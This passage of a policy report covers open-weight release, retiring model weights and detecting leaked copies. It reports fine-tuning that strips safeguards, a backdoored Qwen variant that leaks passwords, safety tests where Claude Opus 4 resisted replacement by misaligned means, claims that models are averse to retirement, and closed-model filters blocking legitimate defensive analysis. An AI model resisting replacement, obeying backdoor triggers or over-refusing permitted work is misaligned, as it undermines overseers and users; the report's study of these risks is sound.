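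The earlier comparison, about making one more copy, assumed a small chance of theft. Once the weights are public, criminals and rival states will almost certainly have them, so the developer has to compare the whole benefit of release with all the harm the model would make possible beyond what other downloadable models already allow. The developer also gives up its commercial lead.

### What publication offers

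Researchers can study a published model's internals without asking the developer. Thinking Machines, an American AI company that publishes models, writes in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that this is how researchers learned that safety training is shallow. They found that a model's refusals depend largely on a single pattern in its activations and on the first few words of its answer. Supervised white-box access might have led to the same discovery, but only if the developer had approved the researchers and their question.

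Private users get what the bank or ministry in the previous section wanted, without negotiating a contract or fearing that the supplier will cut them off. They can also adapt the model to languages and trades that its developer neglected.

Publication lowers prices because any company with servers can offer the model to customers. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* argues that competition between these hosts pushes prices towards the cost of computing, and that this is largely why Chinese models do well. In the year to February 2026, Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and American models for 36.5%.

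Defenders need models that will help analyse attacks. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to use leading closed models to analyse the intrusion, but their safeguards wrongly classified the work as an attack and blocked it. Hugging Face finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own servers. A hosted service with fewer restrictions for verified defenders could also have worked, but Hugging Face would have needed an account before the attack began.

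### How easily safeguards come off

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) concludes that enough fine-tuning can undo the safeguards of any model. Developers of open-weight models can only hope to make this laborious. They also can't correct mistakes in copies that people have already downloaded. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its hosted GPT-4o after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month.

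In October 2026, the British non-profit Tech Against Terrorism published a test of 134 models, using 627 requests that someone planning an attack might make. Unmodified open-weight models scored about as well as closed ones, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. All 13 copies in the test with their safeguards removed failed, as The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026) reports. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 out of 100 in its original form and about 3 without safeguards. Few people need to know how to remove safeguards themselves, since Hugging Face hosted more than 29,000 repositories advertising models as uncensored or without safeguards.

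The test measured whether a model gives users what they ask for, not whether anyone could act on the answer. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, can comply with a request without knowing enough to answer it well. Apart from one extremist chatbot, Tech Against Terrorism found no evidence that terrorists were using the models. The results are good evidence that refusals don't protect a published model, but much weaker evidence of how much harm follows, which depends on what the model can do once it stops refusing.

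The most durable safeguard is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites an experiment in which filtering out text about biological hazards made a model more than ten times as resistant to relearning the subject as safeguards added after training did. Casper and colleagues describe a filtering method that used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, though it also discarded many harmless documents. They also cite a less successful attempt with gpt-oss, and say it is an open question whether filtering can work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. Even a well-filtered model can use dangerous information that someone gives it in a prompt or through a search tool.

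*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting weights doesn't address the real weakness, fine-tuning. Researchers removed the safeguards of a closed OpenAI model through the company's own fine-tuning service, using ten examples and spending less than $0.20. But Toh and Jain point out that a company hosting its model can detect such an attack and close the account. The objection is therefore a good reason to guard fine-tuning services more closely, but a weak reason to publish weights.

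### The companies' letter

In July 2026, reports that US officials might restrict Chinese open-weight models prompted an open letter from companies that make, host or use open-weight models. The first version, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), is dated 24 July and has 25 signatories. PPC Land reported 77 signatories on 27 July. Willison (2026) reported in *Open letters about AI development* that the number had reached 235 by 2 August, including OpenAI.

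The letter concedes that developers lose control of weights once they release them and that modified versions are hard to trace. It still opposes prohibition, arguing that defenders need models as capable as those of attackers and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. It asks policymakers to fund computing power for researchers and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models.

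Anthropic didn't sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a company post that Anthropic had never sought a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also doubts that wide access necessarily favours defenders, because a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years.

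Both sides have money at stake. Many signatories sell the chips and cloud services that open models run on, and Anthropic sells a closed alternative. Critics of stricter scrutiny, including Trump administration adviser David Sacks, warn that safety rules could entrench the largest companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026).

The positions are closer than the dispute suggested, since the letter also supports "rigorous benchmarking and evaluation", and they differ mainly over whether testing should be compulsory before release. The letter calls for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", which is reasonable for a hosted service that can be changed overnight. With published weights, proof of harm would come too late. Amodei's argument about biology is stronger than a general argument against openness, because software companies can often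 fix a flaw in days, but nobody can vaccinate a population that fast. A developer should therefore judge each dangerous skill separately.

The US government's voluntary scheme for testing models before release leaves out open-weight models, so it does little to settle the matter. Tech Brew suggests one reason may be that anyone can remove the safeguards after the review. That would make testing the safeguards pointless, but reviewers could still usefully test what the model can do without them.

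### Steps before general release

A developer can widen access in steps, using what it learns at each step to decide on the next. The idea dates back to at least 2019, when OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 over fears of misuse, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). The sequence below combines the steps that Thinking Machines describes with the researcher downloads that Özcan and colleagues propose.

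| Step | Who has a usable copy | What the developer can learn | What it can't learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests with safeguards removed | The developer | The worst the model can do, as far as testers can bring it out | What people will try |
| Hosted access for selected defenders | The developer | Which weaknesses defenders find, and how long they need to fix them | How the public will behave |
| Hosted fine-tuning and white-box access for vetted researchers | The developer | How much extra training raises dangerous skills | What a rich attacker with private data could add |
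| Monitored public access | The developer | Common kinds of misuse, and how often people attempt them | What people do when nobody is watching |
| Downloads for verified researchers | The developer and every approved group | How the model performs with other tools, hardware and confidential data | Whether every group keeps its copy safe |
| General release | Anyone | Only indirect signs, such as public derivatives and reported incidents | Most private use |

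Testers should try to make a model as dangerous as they can before the developer releases its weights. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI did this with gpt-oss in 2025. The company trained one version on tasks related to creating biological threats, with web browsing, and another on hacking challenges. The modified models still performed worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below the company's "High" level for biological risk.

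Thinking Machines ran similar tests on its Inkling models before publishing them in 2026. It fine-tuned versions to comply with harmful requests, and four outside organisations tested the models for different kinds of harm. The company concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

This standard is sensible for a single release but can drift over a series. Suppose each new model is 10% more useful to attackers than the last, and every developer dismisses the difference as small. Eight releases later, the newest model is more than twice as useful to attackers as the original. A developer should therefore also compare its model with a fixed baseline, such as the best open model of two years earlier.

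Developers of open models can learn from closed ones too. NTIA noted in 2024 that closed models' abilities are a good indicator of what open models will be able to do later. If a closed model of similar ability has been on sale for several months, its provider's misuse reports can be better evidence than a short trial of the new model.

GLM-5.3 went through several of these steps. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for the model's developer, Z.ai, write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that Z.ai first let vetted security partners test the model, then broadened hosted access, and then published the weights. This is partly a company's account of its own conduct. The delay may have helped defenders prepare for the model's hacking skills, but it isn't clear what result would have stopped the release.

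Before a staged release begins, the developer needs to write down the conditions that would stop it. For example, it could agree not to publish if a modified version of the model completes a particular simulated attack, or if defenders have not yet fixed the most serious flaws the model found. Thinking Machines says it hasn't settled what evidence should justify each step, and promises a more detailed framework.

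### Where leaks defeat the steps

The first four steps keep the weights on the developer's machines, so the developer can stop at any of them. But once verified researchers can download the weights, a single leak makes them available to anyone. The Meta model that leaked in 2023 had been available to approved researchers.

If each approved group has an independent 0.5% chance of leaking the weights during a six-month trial (again an illustrative figure), the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with 20 groups and about 63% with 200. With 200 groups, the weights would probably leak before the trial led to a decision on whether to publish them.

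Özcan and colleagues base their approach on biomedical archives such as the UK Biobank, which grant access only to trusted users and hold them to security standards. The comparison works for vetting but less well for the consequences of a leak, since a leaked health record harms the people it describes, whereas anyone who finds a leaked model can use it. Özcan and colleagues also suggest sandboxes, in which researchers experiment with a model without getting the raw weights. Sandboxes are a better choice while the researchers' results could still change the decision about whether to publish the weights.

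A developer should offer downloads only if it would already accept general release as an outcome. Offering them can still reveal faults and help the developer improve the documentation, but it shouldn't be the test of whether the model is too dangerous to publish.

### Three proposals

*Beyond the Binary*, written in July 2025 and posted to a research archive in February 2026, leaves most of the work to developers. They would assess each model against shared risk standards, prepare a plan for staged release, and pay for the vetting, monitoring and sandboxes that restricted access requires. They could still publish most models. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may never be safe to open, which would leave most of the world without them. The more immediate objection is that a careful developer bears these costs alone if a rival publishes a similar model without taking the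 same precautions. The plan depends on common standards, which did not exist when the paper was written.

Toh and Jain's multi-tier model of autumn 2026 would give the decision to regulators or safety institutes. Tier 1 is for learning, and its weights can be open. Tier 2, for research and business, may require registration or restricted downloads. Tier 3 is for frontier systems, whose weights would not be publicly downloadable. The regulator rates a system from 1 to 3 on its capability, its autonomy, the stakes of the field it works in, and its intended use and safety record:

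tier = highest of the four ratings

A modest model that can act for long periods without supervision could therefore be in Tier 3 for its autonomy alone. The developer would have to declare the system's purpose and supply evidence of safety, including whether its safeguards survive hostile fine-tuning. If the safeguards fail, the system gets the narrowest access its tier allows or moves up a tier provisionally. Applied strictly, this rule would restrict even harmless teaching models, since current safeguards rarely survive such fine-tuning. It would work better if the regulator applied it only to models that are dangerous without their safeguards. Toh and Jain acknowledge that their scheme concentrates capability in fewer hands and that some developers in other countries will publish their weights anyway.

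Leading laboratories want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. The Manhattan Institute, a US think tank, proposes granting them this protection if they commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passes an independent risk evaluation. A developer that doesn't want the protection could ignore the scheme.

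The schedule is the plan's main attraction, because businesses could choose American models knowing that successors would follow. It is also the main weakness, because failing a model would break the schedule, giving both the laboratory and its customers reasons to press the evaluator for a pass. The institute itself says the range of suitable models is narrow, since they must compete with Chinese ones, be safe to publish, and not expose the laboratory's intellectual property. If a laboratory has no such model when a release is due, the evaluator must be free to postpone the release without the laboratory losing its legal protection.

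### What holders must do for themselves

An organisation that downloads a model takes over work that the provider of a hosted model would otherwise do. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* summarises joint guidance on this from Microsoft and NVIDIA.

The holder should first verify the file's origin by checking the publisher's cryptographic signature. If there is none, it can compare the file's hash with one on the developer's own site, and should record the missing signature as an unresolved risk. Testing the model's behaviour can't replace this check. Researchers at ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented processor to hide a backdoor in a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, and the altered model leaked a project's passwords when triggered. A holder that needs a smaller version should compress the signed original itself, because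 a stranger's compressed copy can't be matched to the original by its hash.

Model files in a format called Pickle can also run hidden programs when someone opens them. The holder should prefer a format that contains only data, and load the model for the first time on an isolated machine. A valid signature doesn't show that the original developer trained the model honestly, so even a verified model should have access only to the files and passwords its task requires.

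The holder then has to add safeguards. Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend filters on requests and answers, limits on who can use the model and how often, and human oversight. The holder should test the complete system, including its filters, and repeat the tests after any fine-tuning, because even harmless training data can weaken a model's refusals.

Finally, the holder should keep usage logs and name someone to read them, since no outside provider is watching for abuse. That person also needs to follow reports of new vulnerabilities and misuse techniques. If the model has a fault, the holder has to install the corrected version itself, and may need to tighten its filters or switch the model off until then.

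## Retired models: keeping, depositing or deleting the weights

When a developer withdraws a hosted model, its customers lose access, but the serving machines still hold the weights. Cloud companies, testers and customers with private copies may hold them too. Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, which lists the company's retirement dates, defines a retired model as one that is no longer available, so requests to it fail. Whether to keep, deposit or delete the weights is a separate decision.

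Developers now often have to decide whether to keep, deposit or delete the weights of a retired model. Anthropic retired at least seven models between January and August 2026. OpenAI plans to withdraw its original GPT-5 models and o3 from its API on 11 December, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026).

### Four choices

| Choice | Who benefits | What risk remains |
|---|---|---|
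| Delete every copy | People whose data went into the model without permission; the developer, which has nothing left to guard | A forgotten copy survives; nobody can rerun the model if a complaint comes later |
| Keep encrypted copies offline | Investigators and researchers the developer admits; the developer, which can bring the model back | Theft of both file and key; decay that nobody notices; refusal of access by the developer |
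| Deposit with a third party | Anyone who needs the model after the developer has closed or refused access | Weak security at the third party; disputes over when to release the copy |
| Publish | Former users and outside researchers | Misuse that nobody can stop; disclosure of methods the developer still uses |

Cost is a weak reason to delete a retired model's weights. At an illustrative $0.02 per gigabyte per month, storing a 2 TB model costs $480 a year. Keeping it available for use on one server with eight processors, at $2 per processor-hour, costs about $140,000 a year, but the developer can shut down the server without deleting the weights.

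Theft is a better reason, though the risk is small if the developer stores the key elsewhere. With the earlier illustrative figures, a thief has about a 2% yearly chance of getting one of two encrypted copies and a 1% chance of getting the key, or 0.02% for both. If the model's security value has fallen to $100 million by the time it retires, the expected loss is about $20,000 a year. But some models will be retired while they are still dangerous. Anthropic deprecated Claude Mythos Preview, which can build complete cyberattacks, two months after announcing it, but has not yet set a retirement date.

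A deposit is most useful if the developer might go out of business. In a bankruptcy, creditors may treat the weights as property to sell, and the highest bidder may have poor security. The deposit contract should cover insolvency and list the events that release the copy, such as a court order or the developer's closure. A lawyer should check that the contract's terms would hold against creditors.

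An escrow agent holding an encrypted file can't tell whether it contains the right model, an older one or random numbers. So before sealing the deposit, the developer should decrypt the file and run the model in front of the agent, on a machine the agent has inspected. The deposit also has to include the software and settings needed to run the model. Someone other than the agent should hold the key, because otherwise the agent would have a usable copy.

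Publishing the weights of a retired model makes sense when the model adds little to what people can already download. In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI published the weights of Grok 2.5, which Musk described as its best model of the previous year. A developer that is unsure can leave the model in the archive for now.

### Who might need the model again

Investigators may need a retired model to explain past harm. Suppose a patient sues in 2028 over advice a model gave in 2026. The logs, if they survive, show what the model said, but an expert with the weights can also repeat the question with small changes to see whether the error was a fluke. This test works only if the developer has also kept the system prompt (the standing instructions the model received), the filters and the sampling settings. Investigators may also want to examine a retired model if someone discovers a backdoor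 in one of its successors.

Researchers need old models to repeat published work and to measure how models change. TecAdmin reports that Google planned to redirect requests for its hosted Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash models to newer ones automatically from 1 December 2026. A researcher who missed the notice could then unknowingly test a different model from the one named in the code.

Users who depend on a model gain little from stored weights alone, because they need a running service or enough time to switch to another model. Anthropic gives customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. Some users also object to any replacement. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, six months after a backlash made it reverse an earlier attempt, according to AI Central's *Nothing Lasts Forever*.

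### Anthropic's promise and its later changes

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (4 November 2025) promises to preserve the weights of all publicly released models, and of all models "deployed for significant internal use moving forward", for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic gives four reasons: some users value particular models, researchers can still learn from old ones, models might have morally relevant preferences, and some models behave badly when they expect to be replaced.

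The last reason comes from safety tests. In fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement, especially by a model that didn't share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means, but when the scenario left it no other option, it engaged in what Anthropic calls concerning misaligned behaviour. If models respond to the prospect of deletion, a believable promise not to delete them could make them safer, whether or not they have experiences. The announcement includes no test of this effect.

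Anthropic also promised to interview each model before retirement and keep the transcript with the weights, but it did not commit to doing what the model asks. In a pilot, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was broadly neutral about its retirement. It asked for a standard interview process and more support for users attached to a particular model, and Anthropic acted on both requests.

Anthropic's promise leaves out most of the copies a developer makes, including training checkpoints and research variants that never had significant internal use. It also doesn't specify how many copies the company will keep, where it will keep them, or who may use them. The promise ends if the company closes, which is when outsiders would have the most trouble getting the weights.

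Anthropic has since added an exception to its commitment to preserve weights, and has also extended that commitment. Its constitution for Claude, which sets out the character and values it wants its models to have, allows for "extreme cases", such as a legal duty to delete the weights. In the same passage, Anthropic says it will try to find a way to preserve the weights even if the company ceases to exist. That would require someone outside the company to hold or inherit a copy, so some form of escrow seems the natural method, though the passage doesn't name one.

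Anthropic went further for Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that the model stayed available to paying users of the Claude app and, on request, through the API. Anthropic also gave the model a newsletter, because it had asked in its retirement interview for somewhere to share its reflections. The company made no similar promise for later models, though it hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point.

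### What other developers have said

OpenAI's best-known statement on keeping retired weights is an informal post on X by its chief executive, Sam Altman. When GPT-4 left ChatGPT in April 2025, he wrote that the company would keep the model's weights on a special hard drive for future historians. The post covers only one model and hardly amounts to a retention policy, and a single drive would be a poor way to archive the weights.

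OpenAI and Google publish retirement dates, as Anthropic does. Customers can learn from these dates when requests will fail or go to another model, but not whether the company keeps the weights. A developer could fix this by adding a column to its list that marks each model's weights as kept, deposited, published or deleted.

### Whether a model has a claim to be kept

Tessera and Janus (2025), the founders of a small research group called Anima Labs, make the strongest moral case against retirement. They argue in *On Deprecations* that retiring a language model is wrong because it is at least partly irreversible and closes off options too early. Keeping the weights answers much of this objection, since the developer can restart the model. It doesn't answer all of it, because the model's users will have moved on and its software may no longer run.

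*Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* (Starlight, 2026) reports, based on models' own statements, that many models, especially older Claude models, are strongly averse to being retired. The essay is unfinished, and was written for Anima Labs but not reviewed by its founders. Starlight describes newer models as much less averse, and suspects this is a sign of psychological adaptation to an unhealthy relationship with the developer. On this reading, both aversion and calm are signs of harm, so it is hard to see what answer from a model would count against the theory. Anthropic itself warns that the context and a model's trust in the company can bias the model's interview answers.

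Skeptics think models can't be harmed. One critic, quoted by Mowshowitz, calls current models a "stateless bag of floating point numbers" that companies clone and kill off a billion times a day. A reply there compares the models to people with Korsakoff syndrome, who can't form new memories. The comparison shows that a lack of memory doesn't rule out experience, but it gives no reason to think that models experience anything.

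Other doubts are about Anthropic's motives. The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* suggests that the line between philosophical caution and marketing is getting blurrier. Anthropic does benefit commercially when customers feel attached to Claude, but that doesn't affect whether the argument is right.

A developer can decide whether to store the weights before the two sides agree on whether models have interests. Storage costs a few thousand dollars a year, so even a very small chance that a model has interests could justify keeping the file, and a doubter loses almost nothing by going along with it. Keeping the model in continuous service costs far more, so that decision depends on how likely the model is to have interests. Häggström, in *On model weight preservation*, reports that Mowshowitz welcomed Anthropic's promise but wants more, and those further steps need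 stronger evidence. Publishing the weights would be an odd way to protect a model's interests, since anyone could then retrain the model or run it in any conditions they liked.

### What the law requires developers to keep

The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to keep documents about a model, but not its weights. In the copy published by the Future of Life Institute, they must keep detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, its integration into AI systems, its evaluations and its safety measures for at least ten years after the model goes on the market, and records of serious incidents for at least five years. Article 18 of the AI Act similarly requires providers of high-risk AI systems to keep documentation for ten years. A developer could therefore delete a model's weights on the day the model is retired and still comply with all three rules.

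A lawsuit can require a company to keep a model's weights even when these rules don't. In US federal courts, a party that expects litigation has to take reasonable steps to preserve relevant electronic information, and a judge can penalise one that doesn't. If the dispute is about how a model behaved, its weights could well be relevant. The duty to preserve has no fixed length, so the legal department has to confirm in writing when it ends.

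The Code also does little to protect the weights a developer keeps, because its security rules exempt any model less capable than an open-weight one. Closed models usually stay in service for a year or more, and open models have recently caught up within that time, so many retired models will be exempt before they reach the archive. Post-market monitoring, as the Code defines it, also ends at retirement. The developer therefore has to decide how secure to make the archive.

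### When a regulator orders deletion

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has ordered companies to delete models as well as the data used to develop them. In 2021, it required Everalbum, a photo storage company, to delete facial recognition models developed with users' photos. In 2022, a settlement required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms derived from data it had illegally collected from children. In 2023, the FTC ordered Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, to delete facial recognition images and the algorithms developed from them, and to tell third parties to do the same.

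These were specialised systems, far cheaper to replace than a frontier model. A regulator might hesitate to order the destruction of a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars and serves millions of people, but it may have the power to do so. The European Data Protection Board, made up of the EU's privacy regulators, said in a December 2024 opinion that authorities could order the erasure of a model developed with unlawfully processed personal data if lesser measures were not enough. Copyright owners have asked for the same remedy. In its 2023 lawsuit against OpenAI, *The New York Times* sought the destruction of models that incorporate its articles.

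An order of this kind can cover models that a developer retired years ago. To carry it out, the developer needs to know which training data went into each model and which later models were fine-tuned or distilled from it. The developer can trace those later models with a copy register that records each file's origin. The developer also shouldn't promise anyone, including its own models, that it will keep weights unconditionally, so Anthropic's exception for legal duties is sensible.

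Withdrawal is a weaker remedy than deletion because the developer keeps the weights. Under the Code, a developer may have to withdraw or recall a model from the market if its risks are unacceptable. If one authority orders deletion while a court requires preservation, the developer should ask them to settle the conflict before it alters or deletes the weights. One possible compromise is to keep a single encrypted copy and have the court hold the key.

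### The shutdown procedure

The procedure below is for a closed model that the developer will keep offline. For a complete deletion, steps 4 and 5 do not apply, and step 6 covers every key.

1. List every copy. The register should show the serving copies, backups, compressed and fine-tuned versions, adapters, and copies held by others. The legal department confirms whether any investigation or lawsuit requires some of them to stay.
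2. Remove the serving copies. On the retirement date, the developer stops new requests, shuts down the servers so that their memory clears, and wipes any disk that held decrypted weights. It keeps one master copy for step 4.
3. Recall the copies held by customers and testers. They delete their copies under the terms of their contracts, with a witness, and the developer stops renewing the keys of sealed appliances. A register entry stays open until proof of deletion arrives.
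4. Make the archive. The developer encrypts the final weights under a new key and puts a stated number of copies, normally two, in separate places. The software, settings and filters go with them. The keys, with a backup, go to other sites under other staff.
5. Test that each copy can be restored. Someone who didn't make the archive decrypts the copy on an isolated machine, checks its hash and runs a fixed set of prompts. The answers should match those recorded while the model was in service, apart from small differences due to hardware.
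6. Destroy the surplus keys, meaning every key that opens a copy outside the archive. Any copy under a legal hold keeps its key.
7. Set a review date, usually within a year, and name the person responsible.

As in a move between sites, the master copy should be destroyed only after the archived copy has been tested, but as soon as that test succeeds. Otherwise, archiving adds copies without removing the most exposed one.

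Cloud services complicate step 2. Anthropic's retirement dates apply to the platforms it operates, but Amazon and Google set their own dates for Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version on Google Cloud. A model can therefore still be running at Amazon after Anthropic has retired it. The developer needs a separate end date and deletion report from each partner.

Step 3 will often take longest. For example, OpenAI's withdrawal of o3 from its API does not by itself affect the copy on the classified network at Los Alamos. A customer with a guaranteed transition period can keep its version until that period ends, and the developer should still treat the model as deployed until then.

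### How destroying a key deletes a file

Destroying the key works because nobody can guess it afterwards. A 256-bit key has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, and a machine trying a billion billion every second would need more than 10⁵¹ years to try them all. The method works even for a backup tape the developer has lost. Destroying the key takes seconds, whereas overwriting terabytes on many disks takes hours.

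Usually, a data key encrypts the weights, and a master key, which never leaves a protected device, encrypts the data key. Destroying the master key and its backups is enough if the data key exists nowhere else in readable form. Cloud key services often wait days or weeks before destroying a key, to guard against mistakes, and the model isn't deleted until that period is over.

Destroying the keys does not affect a copy that is already decrypted. If the 300 servers in the earlier example each kept the decrypted weights on disk, and each wipe had an independent 0.1% chance of failing (an illustrative figure), the chance that at least one disk still held the model would be about 26%. If the servers had stored only encrypted files, any left by a failed wipe would be unreadable once the keys were destroyed. Key destruction therefore depends on the developer deciding, at the start of the model's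 life, to write the weights to disk only in encrypted form.

It also depends on the encryption staying unbroken. A thief who copied the encrypted file years ago could decrypt it if someone later finds a flaw in the method. The danger is small if the method is well tested and the key is random, and the model will probably be worth little by the time anyone finds a flaw.

### Keeping the archive readable

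An archive that nobody opens can fail without anyone noticing. Suppose each of two copies has an independent 1% chance of failing each year. If staff test both every year and replace a failed copy from the other, the chance of losing the model over 30 years is about 0.3%. If nobody tests them for 30 years, each copy has a 26% chance of having failed, and the chance that both have failed is 6.8%. Staff should also test the encryption keys every year.

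Because the developer has to run the model briefly for the yearly test, the test could also address some people's concern for the model itself. A reader commenting on Mowshowitz's post *Anthropic commits to model weight preservation* suggests restarting old models from time to time, arguing that this would do more to satisfy their self-preservation than storage alone.

At each review, the person responsible checks whether a legal hold has begun or ended and whether anyone has asked to use the model, and re-estimates its security value. If the hardware that runs the model is becoming unavailable, the developer can convert the software while it still has a working machine to compare the results with. When a review is missed, the safest default is to keep the encrypted copies and alert a senior manager, because an automatic deletion date would destroy the model through an oversight.

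## Detecting a leaked copy and responding to it

The Meta and Mistral leaks that RAND cited in 2024 both began with copies the developer had given to outsiders, and the weights then appeared on a public website.

### The LLaMA and Mistral leaks

In February 2023, Meta began sharing LLaMA, a family of language models, with researchers it approved case by case. Early the next month, a link to the weights appeared on the message board 4chan, CyberScoop reported. Tech Newsday's *Meta's LLaMA leaks* (2023) identifies the uploader only by an alias, "llamanon", and lists two versions, with 7 billion and 65 billion parameters. The link led to a torrent, in which people who download a file also pass pieces of it to others, so Meta had no single server to shut down. Someone also proposed adding the link to Meta's page on the code-sharing site GitHub. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model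 Leaks Online* called the leak the first public one of a major technology company's proprietary model.

Meta could have stopped approving new recipients, but that would not have affected the torrent. The alias gave no clue about which recipient the file had come from.

The second leak began on about 28 January 2024, when a user called "Miqu Dev" uploaded a model named miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face. VentureBeat reports that the model used the same prompt format as Mistral's models and came close to GPT-4 on one benchmark, and that some people guessed the name meant "Mistral quantized". Within days Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked a compressed, watermarked copy of an old model. According to The Decoder, the leaked copy still equalled or beat Mixtral, Mistral's best open model at the time, in most early tests.

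Mensch left a comment suggesting that the uploader "might consider attribution", but didn't ask Hugging Face to remove the file. Removing it would have achieved little, because someone had already published a version converted to a higher-precision format. A developer whose newest model leaked this way would find it hard to respond so mildly.

Both leaks became known quickly because the leakers posted the files where anyone could find them. A spy or a rival company would keep a copy private, so these cases are a poor guide to how soon a developer would notice that kind of theft.

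### Incidents that did not involve weights

Several incidents in 2026 sound like leaks of model weights, but none has been confirmed as one. The developer first has to work out what kind of incident it has, because the remedies differ.

| Incident | What the outsider has | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Leak or theft of weights | The model itself, if the copy is usable | Limit further losses and warn others |
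| Unauthorised use of a hosted model | Answers, until access ends | Cut off access |
| Distillation | A different model that imitates the original | Close the accounts that collect the answers |
| Theft of code or documents | Methods and plans | Replace exposed passwords, repair weaknesses, go to court |

In April, a few members of a private online chat group gained access to Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, according to Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg. One member was a contractor for Anthropic. The group also used information that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup, to guess where the model was hosted. The members could use the model but had no copy of it, so Anthropic could still cut off their access.

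The most serious accusations concern distillation. IBTimes UK's *US Names Six Chinese AI Firms Accused of Stealing Claude, GPT* (2026) reports that in September, US agencies accused six companies based in China of extracting the capabilities of American models on an industrial scale. Anthropic had earlier accused Chinese firms of doing this to Claude through networks of accounts, according to OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026). The same entry reports that Anthropic accidentally published 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool. That code runs alongside the model and doesn't contain the weights.

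Hackers also stole about 5 GB of source code from Mistral and offered it for roughly $25,000, according to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*. The code covers training, fine-tuning and model delivery, so it could help someone who later obtained the weights. Mistral said its core systems were unaffected.

NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* reports that US agents arrested an OpenAI engineer in October and charged him with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. OpenAI said it had no sign so far that he had improperly accessed model weights, according to Lebanon24's *بعد فضيحة إنفيديا… من يحمي أسرار الذكاء الاصطناعي الأميركي؟*, an Arabic summary of a Vox report. The summary also says that a startup's founders got into Anthropic's internal messaging system in less than 12 hours. Staff discuss unreleased models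 there, so an intruder could learn a lot about how Anthropic trains them without accessing the weights.

The lack of a confirmed theft is only weak evidence that none has happened. In December, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. The report cited two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify it. If it is right, neither company has reached the level meant to stop a leading state's standard operations, and a state that stole the weights might also avoid detection.

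### Signs that a copy has left

Unusual outbound traffic is the earliest sign, but a thief can keep it small by sending the file slowly. Sending a 0.5 TB file over 90 days takes about 5.6 GB a day, which would never set off an alarm set at 100 GB a day. The monitoring system should therefore also add up traffic for each account and each destination over several months. If the developer has a bandwidth cap, it should also check long periods of traffic just below the cap.

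The developer can detect a missing copy, even when traffic looks normal, by comparing the copy register with a scan of its storage and with the key service's log. If the service released a key at 3 a.m. and no registered job used it, someone may have decrypted a copy.

People can also get around monitoring that looks for particular files. Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, copied text from confidential documents about chips and data centres into a notes application, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to his own cloud account, according to The Hacker News' *Ex-Google Engineer Convicted for Stealing 2,000 AI Trade Secrets for China Startup* (2026). He started in May 2022, and Google found out in late 2023, after learning that he had presented his startup to investors in China. Someone could copy a decryption key the same way, though not a terabyte of weights.

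If a suspicious file turns up online, the developer can first compare its hash with those in the register. Compression or fine-tuning changes the hash, so the developer can then compare the weights directly. In a sample of 10,000 weights, the correlation between two separately trained models is usually within about 0.02 of zero, whereas the correlation between a model and its compressed copy is typically above 0.9. The comparison takes seconds once the developer has both files.

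A rival service that behaves like the model is much harder to judge, because distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, can produce the same behavior. The service's claim to be Claude or GPT is poor evidence, since a distilled model can learn that claim from those answers. A better test is to prompt the service with meaningless strings of characters. A stolen copy will tend to continue them as the original does, while a model trained on answers to ordinary questions probably won't. A match doesn't prove theft, but it may justify an investigation or a request for a court order.

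### Marking each recipient's copy

A developer that gives every recipient an identical file can't tell from the file who leaked it. It can avoid this by changing each copy slightly before delivery. One method works as follows:

1. The developer secretly chooses a million of the model's weights.
2. For each recipient, it generates a random list of a million plus and minus signs.
3. It raises each chosen weight slightly where the recipient's list has a plus, and lowers it where the list has a minus.
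4. If a copy leaks, the developer subtracts the original weights from the leaked ones and compares the differences with every recipient's list.

No single weight proves anything, because the leaker may have changed it. But a million small agreements add up:

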